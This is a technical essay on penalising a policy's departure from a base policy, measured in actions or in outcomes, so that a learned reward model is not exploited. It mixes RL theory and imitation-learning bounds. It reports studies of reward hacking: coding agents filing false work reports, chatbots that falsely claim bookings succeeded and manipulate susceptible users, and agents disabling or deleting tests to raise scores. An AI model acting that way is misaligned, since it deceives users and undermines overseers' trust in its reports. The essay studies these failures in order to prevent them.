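# Penalising changes in actions or changes in outcomes: keeping a human model's inputs on its training distribution

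## Why must the inputs of a human model stay close to its training data?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts and receives a score, and a training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the score. A summary or a piece of software is good because competent people judge it so, but people are too slow to judge every attempt. Developers therefore train a second system, called a human model, to predict how a person would rate the agent's behaviour or its results, and use its predictions as the score. The most common kind is the reward model, which developers fit to people's preferences between pairs of outputs.

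A human model learns from thousands of rated examples, and its predictions are reliable only on inputs like those. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the human model scores highly, which may include inputs unlike anything a person rated. Developers often penalise the agent for departing from a base policy, a trusted version of the agent that is typically the model before reinforcement learning. It is much less settled whether they should measure that departure in the agent's actions or in the outcomes.

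Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program. The agent spends three hundred steps opening files, editing them and running commands, then writes a report. A human model takes the report as input and outputs a number. Developers already rely on such reports, but the reports omit most actions and are often wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with action logs from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the agents' own records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some learned scorers use more than the report. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes SWE-RM, which predicts from the whole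 record of a software agent's work whether the task will be solved.

### How a human model learns, and why it replaces the person

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model $r$ to minimise

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

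where $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary the person chose and $y_l$ the other one. A gap of 2 between the scores amounts to a prediction that a person will prefer the higher-scoring summary 88% of the time; a gap of zero is a coin toss. For the coding agent, $x$ would be the task and the two $y$s a pair of reports. The loss contains no term for reports that no rater saw. There the score is extrapolation.

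One reason for using the model in place of the rater is the number of ratings that training requires. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million training episodes using about 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation.

The other reason is that an agent can influence the people who score it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Training produced chatbots that falsely reported a successful booking or discouraged the user from travelling. In another setting, only 2% of users were open to manipulation, and the chatbot learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.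 Because the users were simulated, the experiments give little evidence of how often real people would reward such conduct, but they show that training can produce it when it is rewarded.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, suggest having a separate person who never interacts with the agent do the evaluation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a stricter version, in which the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had always followed a fixed, safe policy. A human model fitted to ratings collected before training and then frozen comes fairly close to this, because the agent cannot change ratings already given.

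Once the model is frozen, the agent can no longer influence the rater, but it can still produce outputs on which the model imitates the rater badly. Keeping inputs close to the training data addresses these extrapolation errors, but not the mistakes the model learned from the rater. If raters gave credit to any report that said tests had passed, the model will do the same on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

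### Why optimisation finds the errors

The proxy reward, the score that training optimises, can be written as the true reward, which is what the designers care about, plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring of many reports therefore selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works this out for independent, normally distributed quality and error. On average, the share of a report's lead over the average score that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the two variances are equal, a report that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better in quality.

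That alone would be tolerable, because true reward would still rise with the score, only more slowly. But true reward falls in practice. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies to different degrees against one reward model and had people compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation helped. With more of it, human preference dropped away from the prediction, and in the end the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people liked. Gao and colleagues measured the same curve without the expense of human labels, by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human and training smaller ones to imitate it. For reinforcement learning their fit was

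$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the definition comes below) and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Gold reward climbs, peaks and declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still takes this work as its closest empirical forerunner.

So the error must grow as optimisation proceeds, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the likely reason. Training a reward model of limited capacity finds the parameters that fit best on average over the training data, which come from the starting policy. Once the policy moves, different parameters would fit best, and more data from the old policy will not supply them. A bias towards length is one example. Stiennon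 and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how optimisation can turn such a bias into ever longer answers that score well but help the user less.

For example, a confident list of passed checks might mostly have accompanied sound work in a coding agent's reports under the base policy, so the human model learned to reward the list. Training would then produce longer and more confident lists, and the score would no longer indicate whether anyone had run the checks.

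Collecting new ratings of the current policy's outputs helps. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout training on the Reddit task, and labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on old comparisons 71% of the time. But this method requires new labels throughout training, and if the raters are people the agent deals with, it restores the agent's influence over its ratings, which the frozen model had removed.

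### Measuring a departure

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Suppose the coding agent encounters a failing test and can either repair the code or disable the test. The base policy repairs the code with probability 0.9 and disables the test with probability 0.1. After training, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: the files on disk, the running processes, the transcript so far. It evolves by

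$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s') = \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t=s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $p$ describes how the environment responds. If disabling always works, and repairing leaves the test in place, then one step later the base policy is in a "test disabled" state with probability 0.1 and in a "test intact" state with probability 0.9.

A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the full sequence of states, observations and actions in one episode. Counting observations as part of the state, its probability is

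$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

If an agent meets two such tests and faces no other uncertainty, it repairs both with probability 0.81 under the base policy and 0.64 under the trained policy. In the remaining cases, it disables at least one.

The *occupancy measure* is the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state:

$$\mu_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

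with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A version for state-action pairs counts how often the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$. Let the agent decide about one test at the very first step, and let nothing touch the test afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the starting moment has weight 0.1 and everything after it 0.9. The base policy then spends 0.09 of its discounted time with the test disabled and 0.91 with it intact. For the trained policy the shares are 0.18 and 0.82.

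Three divergences compare a learned distribution $P$ with a base distribution $Q$:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{P_i^2}{Q_i} - 1.$$

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The other two measures use the density ratio, which is an outcome's probability under the learned policy divided by its probability under the base policy. KL divergence is the expected log of this ratio under $P$, measured in nats. Chi-squared is the expected square of the ratio under $Q$, minus one. The table gives all three for the repair-or-disable choice, and again for a case where the base policy almost never disables a test.

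| Probability of disabling the test | Density ratio | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base 0.1, learned 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| base 0.001, learned 0.1 | 100 | 0.099 | 0.37 | 9.8 |

Total variation hardly notices the difference between the rows. KL grows about eightfold and chi-squared almost ninetyfold. For a human model the large ratios are the worrying ones. Among a thousand rated examples from the base policy, about one would show a disabled test in the second case, and the trained agent then produces such examples a tenth of the time. (A limit on the chi-squared divergence of the human model's inputs also limits how far its average error can grow.)

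### Four places to put the penalty

These quantities form a chain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\longrightarrow\;P_\pi(\tau)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_\pi(s)\;\longrightarrow\;P_\pi(x).$$

Action probabilities, together with the environment's responses, determine which trajectories occur. Counting the states along those trajectories, ignoring their order, gives the occupancy measure. The last item, $x$, is everything the human model takes as input before it gives a score. For the coding agent, $x$ is the report, which is a small part of the final state, and many different trajectories can end in the same report. A designer can place a penalty at any link in this chain. An action penalty acts on the action probabilities. An outcome penalty acts on the distribution of states or results, and the main example is the occupancy penalty. An input penalty is an outcome penalty measured only on $x$.

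The usual choice is the action penalty. In the notation of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, with $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward and $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ for its discounted average under $\pi$, training maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) \;-\; \lambda\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

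The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of departure. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a per-step divergence, an average over steps. Language-model training more often charges the summed divergence, the expected total over an episode: three hundred steps at 0.044 nats each come to about 13 nats. The counterpart that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) \;-\; \lambda\,\sqrt{\chi^2\big(\mu_\pi\,\big\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big)}.$$

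The second formula changes both the space and the divergence, so any advantage it has could come from either change. It is also harder to use, because the training procedure has to estimate occupancy ratios from samples, whereas a language model's action probabilities can be read directly from its output.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the KL penalty into training from human feedback, taking it from work by Jaques and colleagues on dialogue systems. They wrote of staying within "the range where r is valid". Stiennon and colleagues then made the penalty part of a method that others copied, subtracting $\beta \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)]$ from the reward of each summary. Their stated aims were to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs from straying too far from those the reward model had seen in training. Two years later, Gao and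 colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but at any given KL distance the gold reward was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL term a last-resort hedge because it limits how far the policy moves without correcting the faulty proxy. The paper also cites recent large training runs that succeed without the term. However, its clearest example trains on rule-based rewards. Unlike a human model, a rule that compares an answer with a known solution has no training distribution for its inputs to leave.

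In the summarisation work, the policy wrote fewer than 48 tokens and the reward model read all of them. Actions, trajectory and input were the same object, so limiting one limited the others. For the coding agent, the three are different. The action penalty compares the two policies only at states the trained agent visits. If the agent reaches a state the base policy would hardly ever reach, and behaves there as the base policy would, it incurs no penalty at that step. Gao and colleagues add that very small, well-targeted changes to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. This leaves open which of the three must be limited for the human model to stay reliable.

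## How can a small change in action probabilities cause a large change in outcomes?

A coding agent that works for a thousand steps can depart from its base policy at each one, and later steps may not undo the effects of an earlier departure. The total change depends on both the policies and the environment, and there is an exact formula for the policies' contribution.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

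Take one trajectory and divide its probability under the learned policy by its probability under the base policy. Both probabilities contain the same starting term and the same environment responses, so these cancel:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tau)} = \frac{p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

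The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per step. Its average over the learned policy's trajectories is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. To work out that average, hold the state at step $t$ fixed and average over the action. This gives the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in that state. Then average over the states that the learned policy reaches at step $t$. The result is the chain rule:

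$$\text{KL}\big(P_\pi \,\big\|\, P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The summed divergence that language-model training usually penalises is therefore the KL divergence between the two policies' trajectory distributions. The environment cancels out of the ratio but still affects the expectation, because it helps determine which states the agent reaches. This holds only if both policies act in the same environment. If the learned policy sometimes takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite. A discounted sum of the per-step divergences is the KL divergence between distributions over trajectories that stop with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

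### A thousand small chances

Suppose the coding agent has a job of 1,000 steps, and at every step it might delete the only copy of the test suite. The base policy does so with probability 0.0001 per step and the learned policy with probability 0.002. Nothing restores the tests, and once they are gone the two policies act alike. The KL divergence of one decision is

$$0.002\,\ln\frac{0.002}{0.0001} + 0.998\,\ln\frac{0.998}{0.9999} \approx 0.0041 \text{ nats}.$$

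Training raises the chance that the tests are missing at the end from $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or 9.5%, under the base policy to $1-0.998^{1000}$, or 86.5%, under the learned one. A developer who looked only at the size of the change in action probabilities would wrongly conclude that training had barely changed the agent.

The chain rule gives the divergence of the whole trajectory. On average the learned policy faces this decision $0.865/0.002 \approx 432$ times, because it stops facing it once the tests are gone. The summed KL is therefore about $432 \times 0.0041 \approx 1.77$ nats. Now ignore everything about the trajectory except whether the tests exist at the end. The KL divergence between these two-valued outcomes is

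$$0.865\,\ln\frac{0.865}{0.095} + 0.135\,\ln\frac{0.135}{0.905} \approx 1.65 \text{ nats}.$$

The missing 0.12 nats come from timing, because when the learned policy deletes the tests, it tends to do so earlier. The other two divergences grow in the same way.

| Divergence | One decision | Whole trajectory | Final result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0019 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| KL (nats) | 0.0041 | 1.77 | 1.65 |
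| Chi-squared | 0.036 | 9.1 | 6.9 |

A high density ratio applies to a much larger share of the learned policy's behaviour when we compare outcomes instead of single actions. The ratio is 20 for a single deletion, and the learned policy deletes in one decision in 500. The ratio is lower, about 9, for the result "tests missing", but that result occurs in almost seven episodes in eight. The per-step KL was small because deletion was rare at any one step, but a deletion is likely at some point in a long episode.

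For episodes of a fixed length, it makes little difference whether a developer penalises the average or the sum, since a larger coefficient $\lambda$ makes up for dividing by the number of steps. Penalising the average becomes dangerous when the developer reuses a coefficient or threshold from short tasks on long ones. With each decision held at 0.0041 nats, the learned policy has deleted the tests in 2% of episodes after 10 steps, 18% after 100 and 86.5% after 1,000.

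### Pivotal steps and unstable dynamics

A single decision can also cause a large change in outcomes. Suppose the agent has just one opportunity in its 1,000 steps to delete the tests, and training raises the probability that it does so from 0.1 to 0.9. That decision has a KL divergence of 1.76 nats, almost exactly the total in the previous example, and the outcomes differ by about as much. Averaged over the episode, the divergence is only 0.0018 nats per step. A developer could find this problem by looking at the largest divergence at any step in the episode, but that would not help in the previous example, where no single step stands out.

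Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no limit on the summed KL can limit its maximum over states. In their example, the policies diverge by 1 nat at a state that occurs with probability $p$ and agree everywhere else. The sum is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1. Few outcomes change in this example, because both policies reach that state equally often and at most a share $p$ of episodes can end differently. By contrast, a pivotal state that every episode passes through contributes its full divergence to the sum, and its divergence looks small only when averaged.

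Unstable dynamics are a separate cause, and they matter mainly when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or the insulin dose in the blood-glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use. Consider a system in which

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + a_t.$$

If one action is too large by 0.001 and all later actions stay the same, the state is off by 0.13 a hundred steps later and by 17 after two hundred. The environment enlarges the error, so a small error can change the outcome a lot even if it happens only once and not at an important decision.

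The KL divergence caused by such an error depends on how noisy the policies are. If both add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their actions, and their means differ by $\delta$, the KL divergence of one action is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 0.00005 nats. The environment amplifies the noise as well as the error, so the base policy's own states are widely scattered and the shift is hard to see among them. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, the KL divergence is 50 nats, and the shift is easy to see because the states hardly scatter. The chain rule still holds in an unstable environment, and the final state's KL divergence cannot exceed the trajectory's because the final state depends only on the trajectory. Instability does harm when a change is small as measured by the distance between two actions but not by their probabilities.

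### How far can the visited states shift?

A reinforcement learning algorithm uses experience gathered with the current policy to choose a better one. The new policy may visit different states, where that experience is of little use. Theorists have therefore worked out how much a change in a policy's actions can change the states it visits.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied a cautious update. At each step the new policy follows a candidate policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy $\pi$ otherwise. Their bound uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the old policy would do on average in the same state. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ the largest size, positive or negative, of its average advantage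 in any single state. Then the improvement in discounted reward, $\eta$, satisfies

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The subtracted term accounts for the shift in states. By step $t$, the new policy has followed the candidate at least once with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. If it has never followed the candidate, its states have exactly the same distribution as under the old policy. Otherwise, the proof assumes the worst case. With $\alpha = 0.002$, the probability of following the candidate at least once in 1,000 steps is 86.5%, by the same calculation as for the deleted tests.

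The guarantee holds only for very small changes. Kakade and Langford recommend $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.999 and $\mathbb{A}$ is a tenth of $R$, the new policy would follow the candidate policy at one step in 40,000 on average.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. They estimate the new policy's reward as if it visited the old policy's states. Its true reward is at least this estimate minus

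$$\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the largest total variation between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The penalty grows with the square of $\alpha$ because the estimate goes wrong only when the new policy has departed earlier and departs again now. For $\gamma = 0.999$ the factor in front of $\varepsilon\alpha^2$ is about four million. Schulman and colleagues note that a penalty of this size would allow only very small updates. Their practical algorithm instead caps the KL divergence of each update, averaged over the states the old policy visits, because a separate cap for every state is impractical. The version with the maximum is still where theory for language models starts, for example in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

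Unlike a penalty towards a base policy, a cap of this kind also limits each update only relative to the previous policy. Many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started, so the cap alone will not keep a human model's inputs near its training data.

For that purpose the more useful result is one by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, because it compares the occupancy measures of any two policies directly:

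$$\sum_s \big|\mu_\pi(s)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The proof combines two worst cases. In the first, a change in action probabilities moves as much probability as it can to different next states, which is at most twice the average total variation. In the second, the moved probability stays in the wrong states for the rest of the discounted future, which lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

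Suppose $\gamma = 0.999$ and the average total variation is 0.001, so that the policies choose differently about once in a thousand steps. The right-hand side is then $2 \times 0.999/0.001 \times 0.001 = 1.998$. The left-hand side cannot exceed 2, the value it takes when the two policies have no states in common, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Li and colleagues report a similar failure for language models, where a classical bound for a response of 4,096 tokens allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that cannot exceed 1.

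A vacuous bound is not evidence that the states do shift. That depends on the environment. Suppose the base policy never deletes the tests and the learned policy does so with probability 0.001 per step. The learned policy then spends

$$\frac{\gamma \times 0.001}{1-\gamma\,(1-0.001)} \approx 0.50$$

of its discounted time with the tests gone, and the base policy spends none. Half of the occupancy has moved. Now suppose the agent answers a stream of unrelated questions, so that its answer to one has no effect on which question comes next. The same change in action probabilities moves the occupancy of the questions by exactly zero. A bound that uses only the action probabilities and $\gamma$ has to cover both cases, so it cannot be much tighter than this one.

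### Compounding error in imitation learning

Imitation learning researchers have studied the same problem for longer. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour. The expert corresponds to the base policy, and the learner's mistakes correspond to departures from that policy.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and that the learner picks a different action from the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Then the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The bound has two factors of $T$ because the learner can make a mistake at any step, and a mistake can affect every later step if it takes the learner to states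 that no recording contains. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average along the expert's path, but the bound allows an extra loss of 100.

Losses of this order do occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\epsilon$. When it has to use its own previous output, its expected number of mistakes is

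$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12,$$

which comes to about 47 for the numbers above.

The extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to repair. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly in $T$. Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers $\epsilon$ by running the learner, asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retraining on the answers.

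An action penalty is closer to this setting than to the earlier one, since it also compares the policies at the states the trained agent visits. But this doesn't help with the deleted tests, because even the base policy can't restore them. So $u$ is close to the number of steps remaining, and $uT\epsilon$ is again of order $T^2\epsilon$.

### When the horizon stops mattering

For more than a decade researchers read the quadratic bound as a basic weakness of learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the length of the task can drop out altogether. Their learner chooses, from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is the log loss, which is also how language models learn to predict text. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at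 least $1-\delta$ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $R$ is the range of the total reward. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recordings, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of $R$ at 95% confidence. The number is the same for recordings of ten steps and of ten thousand.

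The proof uses the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a trajectory. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and so see the same states, which makes this probability the same whichever of them is in control. A learner that rarely disagrees anywhere along the expert's trajectories therefore rarely disagrees along its own. Errors usually compound in the switch from the expert's states to the learner's, but here the switch does not make disagreement more likely. A trajectory with a disagreement loses at most $R$, however early the disagreement comes.

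The earlier result is still correct, because the two analyses fix different quantities. Ross and Bagnell fix the share of *steps* with a mistake. If mistakes occur independently, a share of 0.0001 means that 9.5% of thousand-step trajectories contain at least one. If each of those trajectories loses the full 1,000, the average loss is 95, just under Ross and Bagnell's limit of 100. Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings, which limits the share of *trajectories* with a mistake.

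The result also assumes that neither the set $\Pi$ nor the range $R$ grows with the length of the task. $\Pi$ would grow if the learner had separate parameters for every step. $R$ stays fixed if the only reward is a single score for the final report, but a reward of up to 1 at every step makes $R$ equal to the number of steps, and the shortfall then grows linearly. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, as a language model does, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of $n$. It is still independent of length when the total reward has a fixed range, but with rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow quadratically.

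Likewise, when a penalty on actions fixes a limit on the average divergence per step, it allows more total change as the task gets longer, but a fixed limit on the sum does not. By Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues use to turn KL into a bound on total variation, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. If the summed KL is 0.02 nats, the probability of any outcome can change by at most 10 percentage points, however long the episode is. Over 1,000 steps, that limit allows an average of 0.00002 nats per step, about two hundred times less than in the example of the deleted tests. A limit this tight would leave reinforcement learning very little room to improve the agent.

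### Continuous actions

Growth in the discrete setting is quadratic at worst. With continuous actions it can be exponential, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove. Their setting looks harmless. The expert is deterministic and smooth, and the system is stable, in the sense that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody acts at all. The learner sees only recordings and does not know the dynamics. They construct a family of such tasks in which a learner can match the expert's actions to within an error proportional to $\epsilon_n$ on the recorded states. Yet for any learner of a simple kind, there is a task in the family where the error in use is at least proportional to

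$$\min\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. Over 100 steps the factor $1.05^H$ is about 130, and over 200 it is about 17,000.

Small errors can multiply even in a stable system. The construction that shows this uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings are not enough to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would copy the expert poorly. A learner that copies the expert well therefore makes one of the two systems unstable, and its small errors multiply there. In simulations of one such system, policies trained by standard imitation with a squared-error loss drifted steadily away from the expert. In the long run, random actions did better than any of the learned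 policies.

The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth. In the simulations, a policy built on a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct courses of action, drifted less, and it did better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) responds to these lower bounds by studying the two remedies in its title. If the system itself may be unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth.

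None of this contradicts the results for discrete actions, which assume that the learner can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is a reasonable aim with a finite list of actions, but it is hopeless when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous, because a learner may come within a millionth of the right steering angle every time and never hit it. The total variation between the two policies is then 1, its maximum, in every state, so the quadratic bound holds but is too loose to be useful. Rounding the actions to a grid does not help, since the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

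It is unclear how often real tasks behave like the constructed ones. Foster and colleagues trained imitators for a simulated walking robot, a task with continuous actions, and for an Atari game. With rewards scaled to a fixed total, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the robot task, and it shrank slightly as the Atari task got longer.

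## When do penalties on actions and penalties on outcomes measure the same thing?

When a chatbot writes a single reply, the reply is both its action and what the human model reads, and there are no later steps in which a small change could grow. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an action penalty and an occupancy penalty are equal in this case, and that for KL they stay equal when every token counts as a separate action. They expect the two penalties to diverge once developers train language-model agents over many turns or with tools, but neither tools nor a random environment is enough to make them diverge.

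### Whole replies and single tokens

Suppose a prompt $s$ arrives with probability $\mu_0(s)$, whichever policy is in use, and the model answers with a whole reply $a$. The occupancy measure of the pair is $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, so the prompt's probability cancels from the density ratio:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)} = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)}.$$

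KL, chi-squared and total variation are all *f-divergences*. An f-divergence is the average, under the base distribution, of a convex function $f$ of the density ratio, with $f(1)=0$. Since the density ratios for occupancy and for actions are the same, every f-divergence between the occupancy measures equals the same f-divergence between the action distributions, averaged over prompts.

Now let each token be an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and adding a token leads to exactly one next state. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) models text generation in this way, as a deterministic tree of tokens. Any given text has only one path leading to it. The occupancy of a state and action at depth $t$ is therefore $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ times the product of the action probabilities along that path, and the log of the density ratio is a sum of log action ratios. A departure at step $i$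 appears in this sum for every pair from step $i$ onwards, and those pairs have a total weight of $\sum_{t\ge i}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t = \gamma^i$. Averaging gives

$$\text{KL}\big(\mu_\pi\,\big\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the action divergences; multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ would turn it into an average. The undiscounted counterpart is the chain rule for whole trajectories, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Young, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses as background for its training method.

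Chi-squared has no such equality for tokens, because it multiplies along a sequence, whereas KL adds. Suppose a model makes 100 independent choices, and training changes the probabilities of each from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 4.4 nats whether the designer adds up the choices or treats the whole sequence as one action. The chi-squared divergence is 0.11 for each choice, which adds up to 11, but it is $1.111^{100}-1$, or about 37,600, for the whole sequence. A designer who uses chi-squared must therefore decide whether the action is a token or a reply, because the penalty is very different in the two cases.

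### Discarding detail cannot increase a divergence

Many human models read much less than the trajectory. Let $x$ be anything that the trajectory $\tau$ determines, such as the final report, the files at the end, or simply whether the tests still exist. The trajectory divergence then splits exactly:

$$\text{KL}\big(P_\pi(\tau)\,\big\|\,P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tau)\big) = \text{KL}\big(P_\pi(x)\,\big\|\,P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P_\pi(\tau\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tau\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

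*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this identity for any observed variable and any hidden one. The last term cannot be negative, and the left-hand side is the summed action KL. It follows that

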